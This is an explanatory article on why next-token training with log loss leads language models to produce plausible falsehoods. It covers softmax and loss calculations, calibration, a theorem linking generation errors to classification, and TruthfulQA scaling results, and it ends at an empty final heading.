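# How maximum-likelihood next-token training produces fluent falsehoods

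## What next-token training optimises

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers build one by *pretraining*, in which they run the network over an enormous body of human writing, most of it from the web, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each piece that actually came next. A chatbot answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, starting from the question. The answers are nearly always fluent, but some are false. Researchers call a plausible, fluent, false statement a *hallucination*.

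Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put daily questions to several leading chatbots for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found many accurate answers, but also outdated information that the chatbots presented as current. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Even Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate, gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and declined or partly answered the rest.

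### From scores to whole texts

The pieces of text are *tokens*: words, or fragments of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of the vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand. For each token in it the network computes a *score* (the technical word is *logit*), which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

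p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax converts these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. It never outputs exactly zero, so even a token that makes no sense in context keeps some probability.

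To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is in the text, to "Darwin".

This one-step predictor is also a model of whole texts, because of the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

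The bar means "given". The probability of the entire sequence is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. Aboulalaâ calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, which is too many to list their probabilities one by one, but the chain rule determines them all indirectly.

A model that only predicts the next token still assigns probabilities to whole sentences, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Paris". These probabilities estimate how often such sentences turn up in text, so a high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

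### The log loss

During pretraining the network receives a real passage and, at every position, predicts the token that follows. The penalty at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow:

loss = −log p(token that occurred)

With the natural logarithm, the loss is measured in *nats*. The loss is 0.51 nats when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, and 1.20 nats when it gives 0.3. Halving the probability always adds 0.69 nats, or one bit. The loss is zero at a probability of 1, reaches 4.61 nats at 0.01, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

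The *log loss*, which many papers call *cross-entropy*, is the average of this penalty over all the tokens in the training text. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the parameters that minimise the log loss are the ones that make the whole training text most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The formula contains only the probability of the token that occurred, but the other tokens' probabilities still matter because all the probabilities must sum to one.

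Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss instead, called *perplexity*. If a model gives 0.6 to one token and 0.3 to the next, its average loss is 0.86 nats and its perplexity is 2.36. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn against using perplexity to compare models that split text into tokens differently. Perplexity falls whenever a model predicts the text better, whether the text is a page of conspiracy theories or a page of an encyclopaedia.

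### The lowest loss a model can reach

Suppose that some process produces texts, each text x with probability P(x), and that the model gives it probability Q(x). The model's expected loss is then −Σ P(x) log Q(x). Adding and subtracting log P(x) splits this in two:

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The sum before the plus sign is the *entropy* of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The sum after the plus sign is the *forward KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures the gap between data and model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the process that produced the text. A model with those probabilities is a *perfect predictor*.

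A small example shows how the two parts behave. Say that after the words "She sat down on the", 60% of writers continue with "sofa" and 40% with "couch". A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.67 nats, and all of it is entropy; no amount of further training can bring it down. A more confident model, with 0.9 on "sofa" and 0.1 on "couch", has an expected loss of 0.98 nats, and the extra 0.31 is the divergence. A model that gave "couch" no probability at all would have an infinite loss. (The divergence here averages over the data. Swap the roles of P and Q, so that it averages over the model's own output, and it penalises quite different mistakes.)

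Aboulalaâ distinguishes two reasons why real training falls short of this ideal. First, the process behind human writing is unknown, and developers have only a finite corpus from it. A model that reproduced the corpus frequencies exactly would fit the corpus very well but give zero probability to every new sentence. Networks avoid this because texts with similar continuations end up with similar internal representations, so what a network learns from one context carries over to others. Second, no setting of the parameters is likely to match the true distribution exactly, so training at best finds something close to the nearest distribution the network can represent.

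### What one training step changes

Training uses *gradient descent*, which computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss on one token is −z + log Σ_u exp(z_u), where z is the score of the token that occurred. When this is differentiated with respect to any token's score, the logarithm contributes that token's predicted probability, and the −z term contributes −1 if the token is the one that occurred. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the result, which is the predicted probability minus a target of 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others.

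Applied to Jurafsky and Martin's example, with "all" as the word that really came next:

| Next token | Score | Probability | Gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | +0.08 |

Descent moves against the gradient, so the score of "all" rises and the other three fall in proportion to their probabilities. If the scores moved by the full amounts in the table, the probability of "all" would go from 0.44 to 0.64. In practice, the step changes the network's weights, which then shifts the scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient shrinks with one minus the probability of the token that occurred, so a token the model already predicts with near certainty changes almost nothing.

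Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, reach the same conclusion through reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards. They rewrite the log loss as a reward scheme in which the token that occurred receives a reward of one divided by its probability. Every other token receives zero, with no explicit penalty, and loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

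Suppose a page contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and just before the last word the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5, "Poland" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.2, counting each as a single token. "Poland" would also make the sentence true and "Paris" would make it false, but the gradient on both is +0.2, so training pushes both down equally. If another page mistakenly ends the sentence with "Paris", the gradient is −0.8 on "Paris", +0.5 on "Warsaw" and +0.2 on "Poland", so training raises the false answer and lowers both true ones.

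Averaged over all the texts that share an opening, the gradient on a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the share of those texts in which it came next. This average is zero when the two are equal, as they are for the perfect predictor. If 3% of the relevant sentences put Curie's birth in Paris, a model that fits them exactly gives "Paris" a probability of 3%. Such a model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies, but these are the frequencies with which tokens come next, so a model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still give a false statement a high probability.

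Aboulalaâ writes of next-token training that "no term in its objective refers to the world", and Jurafsky and Martin agree that these training algorithms have no way to enforce correctness or truth. This is right about the formula, but training can still teach facts. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own*, and a model must learn the name Virginia Woolf to predict its last words well. Most people who write that sentence write it correctly, so the right answer also gives the lowest loss. The log loss does not distinguish this case from one where most writers are wrong.

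### Base models, assistants and two kinds of falsehood

A network fresh from pretraining is a *base model*. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The later stages that turn it into an assistant are called *post-training*. Jurafsky and Martin describe two. In instruction tuning, developers continue training with the same log loss on a collection of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning or a similar method then makes the preferred kind more likely. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of an MIT lecture, describes reducing hallucinations as an important aim of post-training. One way is to have the model express uncertainty. The chatbots that Full Fact questioned had been through all these stages,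 so their errors alone don't show how much pretraining contributed.

The word "hallucination" also covers too many kinds of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no agreed definition among researchers, and most of the papers it discusses report a single error rate for everything. To understand what the training objective does, we need to distinguish errors by where the false content came from. An *imitated falsehood* is one that a model outputs because people often write it, like a popular myth. A *fabrication* is one that the model composed itself, such as an invented date of birth or a reference to a nonexistent paper.

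In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tried to make a similar separation by experiment. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models, checked the individual facts automatically, and searched large pretraining corpora for some of the false ones. Their categories are a little different: the corpus contained the wrong fact (or a fact taken out of context), the right fact, or neither. When models wrote code that imported non-existent software packages, the invented names often appeared in the corpora exactly as the models had given them, which points to imitation. When models named the wrong universities for US senators, the corpora often contained the right information. The models are now old, and finding a falsehood in a corpus doesn't prove that the model took it from there, so the cases are better evidence that both kinds of error exist than of how common each is.

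Kalai and colleagues consider a model trained on a corpus with no errors, an assumption they admit is unrealistic. Such a model would still generally produce false statements about facts that follow no learnable pattern. Their standard example is birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for every right one and log loss favours spreading probability across plausible dates. Removing every myth from the training text would therefore eliminate imitated falsehoods but not these fabricated ones.

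## Why log loss rewards a plausible guess

Suppose a training text contains the words "Ines Varga's birthday is", and the model has never read about Ines Varga. It has read thousands of sentences of this form, nearly all ending with a date, but nothing in them favours one date over another for her. For simplicity, we count a whole date as one token and ignore leap years.

If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, each gets 1/365, and the loss is ln 365 = 5.90 nats whichever date the text gives. If it instead puts 90% on "I don't know" and spreads the other 10% evenly over the dates, each date gets 1/3650, and the loss is 8.20 nats. The loss is higher because the writer had the date, which the model didn't have, and wrote it down.

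Log loss also penalizes false confidence. A model that picks one date at random and puts 90% on it gets a low loss once in 365 times and a high loss otherwise, for an average of 8.18. Spreading the probability evenly over all 365 dates gives the lowest expected loss, and it fairly represents what the model has learned. The problem arises when a program generates text, because it has to draw one token. It might output "Ines Varga's birthday is 14 May". A date drawn this way is wrong 364 times out of 365, and nothing in the sentence shows that 14 May had a probability of only 0.3%.

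Something similar happens with real people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained assistant, so pretraining may not be the only cause of these wrong answers.

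### How often a model should abstain

Some writers do admit that they don't know a date. Let q be the share of texts in which the writer abstains after an opening like this one, and let a be the probability that the model gives to abstaining. If the model spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its expected loss is

L(a) = −q ln a − (1 − q) ln((1 − a)/365)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = q, so expected loss is lowest when the model abstains as often as writers do. If writers abstain 2% of the time, a model that also abstains 2% of the time has an expected loss of 5.88 nats, and one that abstains 90% of the time has a loss of 8.04.

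This result does not depend on what the model has learned about the person. For someone whose birthday the model has memorised, such as Einstein, the 365 disappears from the formula, but the minimum is still at a = q. If writers abstain equally often about Einstein and Ines Varga, so does the model with the lowest loss. Not knowing Varga's birthday affects only how the model divides the remaining 98% of the probability among dates.

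A base model can still learn to abstain where writers do. Biographers often write that a medieval saint's date of birth is unknown, so a good predictor continues such sentences the same way. But these abstentions reflect what the biographers knew. An obituary writer knows the date, and people who don't know someone's birthday rarely begin a sentence about it. No writer knows which facts a future model will fail to learn, so the abstentions in a corpus can't match the gaps in the model's knowledge. Adding more abstentions wouldn't fix this. If half of all sentences about birthdays ended in "I don't know", the loss-minimising model would abstain half the time, even on Einstein, and would still invent a birthday for Ines Varga the other half of the time.

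### Generating text and judging it

Kalai, Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang generalised the birthday problem into a theorem about all kinds of errors. They released a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). As in Kalai's lecture notes, they assume the training text contains no errors, so any errors the model makes must come from somewhere else.

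Their set-up starts with a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. V is the set of valid texts, including "I don't know", and E is the set of errors, which contains the rest. Their sizes are |V| and |E|. As before, P(x) is the probability of a text x in the process that produced the data, and Q(x) is its probability under the model. P gives errors zero probability, and the model's error rate is the total probability that Q gives them.

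They then consider a different task, which they call *is-it-valid*. A classifier sees a text and has to label it valid or an error. Half of the test texts come from P and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can do this job: label a text valid if Q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would get from a model that spread everything evenly over errors. The theorem is

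error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that Q gives to the texts above the threshold and the total that P gives to the same texts.

The factor of two comes from comparing each kind of misclassification's share of the test with its share of the generated text. If the classifier labels an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it counts at least twice as much in the model's error rate. If the classifier labels a valid text as an error, the model has given that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. Apart from δ, the model gives all the texts below this threshold the same total probability as the data does. The valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must fall on errors. These valid texts make up half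 as much of the test as of the data, which gives the factor of two again.

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong responses than valid ones. For one birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.005. For a yes/no question the term is so large that the inequality is uninformative, and the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice.

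Four possible models of Ines Varga's birthday show what δ does. In each case 2% of writers abstain.

| Model | Expected loss (nats) | Error rate | Misclassification rate | δ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the date, abstains 2% of the time | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has not learned it, abstains 2% | 5.88 | 97.7% | 49% | 0 | 97.5% |
| Has not learned it, abstains 90% | 8.04 | 10.0% | 49% | 0.88 | 9.5% |
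| Always abstains | infinite | 0 | 49% | 0.98 | 0 |

None of the last three models gives any date a probability above 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up 49% of the test. The three models are equally bad at judging dates, yet their error rates range from 98% to zero. The model that always abstains can have a zero error rate because its δ is huge, but its loss is infinite. The theorem is therefore informative about real models only if training makes δ small.

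The link to classification is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the preprint, uses the example of labelling photographs of pets. With enough examples a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to label each pet with its birthday. Spelling is like telling cats from dogs, which is why large models rarely misspell words. Pretraining is also harder than ordinary classification because nothing in the corpus marks a statement as false.

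A classifier can also fail because it cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so its completion, "her mind" or "his mind", is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

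### Why training makes δ small

Suppose that someone takes a trained model, multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold by a number s, and rescales everything so that the probabilities still sum to one. Let T be the set of texts above the threshold. The expected loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − P(T) ln s + ln(1 − Q(T) + s Q(T))

The derivative of the loss at s = 1 is Q(T) − P(T), and the size of this difference is δ. If δ isn't zero, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so the model hasn't reached a minimum. This derivative has the same form as the gradient on a single token's score, but it applies to a whole group of texts.

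For the model that abstains 90% of the time, T contains only "I don't know", and the derivative is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. Because the derivative is positive, reducing s lowers the loss. At s = 0.0023, the model abstains 2% of the time and matches the one in the second row of the table, which makes ten times as many errors. Log loss therefore moves a cautious model towards guessing, and the model only has to learn to change s.

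The argument applies to any network flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, which is a modest requirement. Even a poor model can have δ = 0, for example one that gives every plausible text the same probability. Vempala emphasises this in his talk about the paper (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*), where he describes this kind of calibration as a weak form of accuracy and says that any local optimum of the log loss has it.

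### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theorem implies that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once indicates how many others the corpus has missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) shows that the estimate is nearly exact by describing a learner that achieves it. The learner memorises each answer it sees and abstains exactly as often as writers do. Otherwise, for questions it hasn't seen, it picks uniformly among the possible answers, like the model in the second row of the table.

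Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by training simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 facts about films. As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The rate stayed below the share because the models also became less calibrated, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration.

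They also deliberately worsened the calibration of T5-Small, a small transformer, by fine-tuning it on invented biographies and repeating 5% of the examples ten times towards the end. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The theory predicts this, but worse calibration reduces hallucination only if the probability moves to something true. The method was also inconsistent. The same late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and repetition at the start of training reduced their errors by only 8–10%.

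The estimate doesn't explain every fabrication. Models have often invented references to books and papers, even though most real publications appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would, so the problem is limited memory rather than missing data.

### Calibration over the meanings of answers

So far each date has been a single token, but a real answer might read "14 May", "May 14th" or "She was born on the fourteenth of May". Log loss scores the exact tokens, so it isn't obvious that a model's probabilities would still match frequencies after adding up all the wordings of the same answer. Much of the earlier evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which the preprint reproduces, show that the base model was well calibrated on such questions and became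 less so after reinforcement learning.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from the model to each open-ended question and grouped them by meaning, usually with the help of a second model. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is *semantically calibrated* if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where the model's confidence is 70%.

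Their explanation of why pretraining should produce this has three steps:

- Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Then reducing the probability of every wording in the largest group, on all such questions, would lower the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type helps.
- Pretraining should already have made any improvement that is easy for the network to learn.
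- The adjustment is easy if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. It generates one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as the eventual answer it must already change the probabilities of the first token. It doesn't need to know the right answer for this.

Only the first step has a full proof. For the other two, they prove weaker versions.

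They then ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and calibration did not depend on size or accuracy. A model that is usually wrong can still be calibrated if its answers vary enough from sample to sample.

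Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with instruction tuning, which uses log loss, were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through *direct preference optimisation*, a form of preference alignment. The third version was significantly miscalibrated. This is because most rewards, unlike log loss, don't give the best score for matching the true probabilities. Suppose a model gives one date a 40% chance of being right and every other date a lower chance. If it earns a point for each correct answer, it does best by always giving that date, so its confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 40%. Reinforcement learning with such a reward won't necessarily break calibration, but nothing in the reward prevents it.

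Reasoning step by step before answering also made models badly calibrated, and it made base models underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. This fits the third step, because a model can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't yet done. To test this more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The add-ons did worst mainly in the cases where models reasoned step by step, which were also the badly calibrated ones.

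The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text. The paper notes that the theory wouldn't predict calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the falsehoods are already in the training data.

Semantic calibration doesn't help a base model get Ines Varga's birthday right. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 0.3% and is right about 0.3% of the time. Sampling 50 answers would show that the model is guessing, because they would be scattered across the year, but log loss doesn't reward the model for saying so.

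### Whether a model has to hallucinate

The theorem is about base models fitted to a limited amount of text. A perfect predictor of error-free text would never make an error, but Kalai and colleagues think training one would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model that only recited its training texts or always output "I don't know" would also be error-free, but it would be a terrible predictor.

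The proof by Kalai and colleagues relies on the model fitting a distribution and never uses the order in which it produces words. They therefore reject the explanation that a model errs because it writes "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has to supply a date. A system that generated whole sentences at once and matched the distribution of human text would also have to write about Ines Varga as often as people do, and it would get the same dates wrong. In the version with questions, they also assume that the training dialogues come from the same distribution as users' questions, which is unrealistic. They expect more errors where their assumptions fail. I think the greater limitation is that the theorem can't give a number for any real model, because nobody can count the plausible texts.

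The preprint argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although several researchers have called it inevitable in general. It's easy to build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. By the theorem, such a system must be badly calibrated, so log loss would never produce it. OpenAI's article makes the same point with a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline any question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little Māori has to work out how confident to be.

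The database shows that hallucination isn't logically necessary, but it avoids hallucinating by never going beyond its list. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied what happens when a model does go further. They used an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that has no questions, doesn't treat abstention specially, and assumes that no evidence separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. In this framework, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data doesn't prevent this. The assumption about evidence is too strong for subjects with learnable rules, like arithmetic, but it is about right for birthdays. Even a miscalibrated model will therefore make errors about birthdays unless it also avoids stating ones it hasn't seen.

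Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing a date, since the base model's probabilities already separate the dates it has learned from those it would be guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has only partly succeeded because most evaluations score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

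## Whether a perfect predictor of web text would be truthful

A model invents a birthday for Ines Varga because it has seen too little text about her. More data would fix that error, so the error doesn't show whether the training objective itself favours truth. A perfect predictor with unlimited training text and capacity would have learned every birthday people have written down, but also their mistakes.

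### A question that a fifth of texts get wrong

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false answer, each a single token. Of the texts that raise the question, 80% give the true answer and 20% the false one. The expected loss depends on how much probability a model puts on the truth:

| Probability of the true answer | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 |
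| 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.999 | 1.38 |
| 1 | infinite |

The loss is lowest when the model gives the true answer a probability of 80%, matching how often the writers get it right. A model that gives it 99% has nearly double the loss, because one text in five contains the false answer, to which that model gave a probability of only 1%. The more truthful model is therefore the worse predictor, and further training would pull it back towards 80%. The pull is weak near 80%, since moving from there to 90% adds only 0.04 nats to the loss, but beyond 99% each tenfold cut in the probability of the false answer adds about 0.46 nats.

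How often the falsehood appears also depends on how a program picks tokens. If it draws them according to their probabilities, the perfect predictor answers this question falsely one time in five. Many tests instead use *greedy decoding*, in which the program always takes the most probable token, and the answer is then true every time. But greedy decoding gives the answer most writers give, so when 80% of texts repeat a myth, it produces the myth every time, whereas random draws would still give the truth one time in five.

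### The apparent writer

The 80% is an average over all the texts that raise the question. A perfect predictor does better than predicting 80% everywhere, because the words before the answer give clues about who is writing, in what setting and for whom. Suppose half the texts come from clinics and encyclopaedias, which answer correctly 98% of the time, and half from discussion forums, which do so 62% of the time. A model that always gives the true answer a probability of 80% has an expected loss of 0.50 nats. A model that recognises the source and matches its rate has a loss of 0.10 on the clinics and encyclopaedias and 0.66 on the forums, or 0.38 on average. Log loss therefore rewards a model for recognising how reliable a source is and reproducing its error rate.

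An earlier mistake in a text is also evidence of where the text came from. If a text already contains one false answer to a question of this kind, there is a 95% chance that it came from a forum, because forums make such errors 19 times as often as the other sites. If errors on different questions are independent within each kind of site, the probability of a true answer to the next question drops from 80% to 64%. A perfect predictor is therefore more likely to make a mistake when the text already contains one.

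A question typed into a chatbot doesn't identify its author, so a model has to rely on whatever the wording suggests. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) describes asking GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, for the closest supermarket. GPT-3 gave the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which may be right for some Americans but was wrong for the researchers, who were in Oxford.

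Cardiologists write that coughing can't stop a heart attack, while people who write chain letters claim that it can. To predict both kinds of text, a perfect predictor must represent the medical answer, the folk answer and the kind of writer who gives each. It can therefore represent the correct answer and still output the false one whenever the text looks like a chain letter.

Some definitions of hallucination are hard to apply to this case. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in the output. The paper distinguishes this from errors of incentive, where training leads a model to sound confident when it is uncertain. Its formal definition, however, counts any output containing a claim that is false in the chosen reference world. A perfect predictor that continues a chain letter with false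 claims meets the formal definition, even though its internal model of the world may be accurate.

### TruthfulQA

A larger model usually has a lower loss, which brings it closer to a perfect predictor. So if web text repeats popular falsehoods, larger models should repeat them more faithfully. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They include the question about coughing and others about law, conspiracies and superstitions.

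Lin, Hilton and Evans built the TruthfulQA benchmark in two steps. They first wrote questions, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as true if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" passed, and they scored informativeness separately.

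One person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question answered 250 of the questions, and 94% of the answers were true. The best model result was 58%, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. These are the shares of GPT-3's answers that human judges accepted:

| GPT-3 parameters | Prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | default | 37% | 73% | 14% |
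| 1.3 billion | default | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | default | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | default | 20% | 98% | 18% |
| 175 billion | encourages truth | 58% | 63% | 21% |
| 175 billion | encourages falsehood | 13% | 98% | 11% |

With the default prompt, each larger GPT-3 model was less truthful than the one before it. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, were also less truthful at larger sizes.

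Part of the fall in truthfulness with model size comes from the scoring, which counts vague or irrelevant answers as true. Small models often gave such answers, while larger models more often gave definite answers that were usually wrong. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size before levelling off. But the scoring can't explain the whole fall, because in a multiple-choice version, where models could not give vague or irrelevant answers, the largest GPT-Neo/J model still scored 12% below the smallest. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

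The choice of questions could also have produced the trend, since Lin and colleagues had selected many that the largest GPT-3 would get wrong. But GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to filter the questions, showed the same decline. Rewording the questions made little difference, and when they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better. On the 380 unfiltered questions, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the third size, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. So the selection exaggerated the decline at the largest sizes but did not create the overall trend.

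*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the result as "unwanted imitation". That fits the 80/20 example, though the table's two extra prompts complicate this explanation. GPT-3's answers were true between 13% and 58% of the time depending on the text before the question, as we would expect from the argument about context. But the prompt that encouraged truthful answers worked mostly by making GPT-3 noncommittal, and it raised the share of answers that were both true and informative only from 18% to 21%.

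### Larger models stopped doing worse

The trend reversed within two years. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports that truthful answers rose from 33% for its 7-billion-parameter model to 57% for its 65-billion-parameter one. *Llama 2* (2023) compares four families of models, and in each the share of answers that are both truthful and informative rises with size, from 26% to 40% for Falcon and from 33% to 50% for Llama 2. All of these are base models, so post-training can't account for the change.

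The appendix to TruthfulQA had already shown scores improving with size among the largest versions of three newer models. A straight line through the multiple-choice scores of InstructGPT, one of the three, reached only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, although Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice. According to a short survey in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), GPT-4 was approaching 60% after reinforcement learning, but nobody had checked whether the questions were in its training data.

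Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found similar reversals on other tasks. They ran Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse. Performance fell and then recovered on six of the tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. They guess that each task contains a *distractor task*. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do the real task. For TruthfulQA, the distractor would presumably be repeating what people usually say. Wei and colleagues call the distractor explanation speculative and did not test it.

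The argument about context suggests a more specific explanation. The questions in these tests usually follow a prompt that describes a writer. The prompt in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Gopher paper, introduces "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" that answers questions. A weak predictor may respond mostly to the familiar wording of the question, whereas a stronger one may also predict that a text about such an AI continues with correct answers. If so, larger base models became more truthful because they became better predictors. None of these papers isolates the effect, and the training corpora were changing at the same time. Gopher's developers, for example, had filtered theirs heavily for scientific sources.

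*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the team behind the benchmark, agrees that truthfulness no longer declines with model size, apparently even for base models, but leaves open whether this is also true of full-sentence answers. In the original multiple-choice version, several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could find the right answer by picking the odd one out. The new version offers one true and one false answer. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Nearly all models scored higher than on the old version, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the flaw.

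The new version also has a flaw. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. According to their web page for the paper, the main reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a small language model, fine-tuned on the answer options alone, reached 83%.

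Some of this asymmetry is natural, because the right response to a misconception is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most revealed the answer, leaving 476 on which the classifier performs close to chance. Fourteen open-weight models ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the full one. The shortcuts don't affect the main finding of 2021, which rests on human judgements of full sentences, but they make a high multiple-choice score weak evidence of truthfulness, especially for a model trained on similar questions.

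### Truthful and untruthful personas

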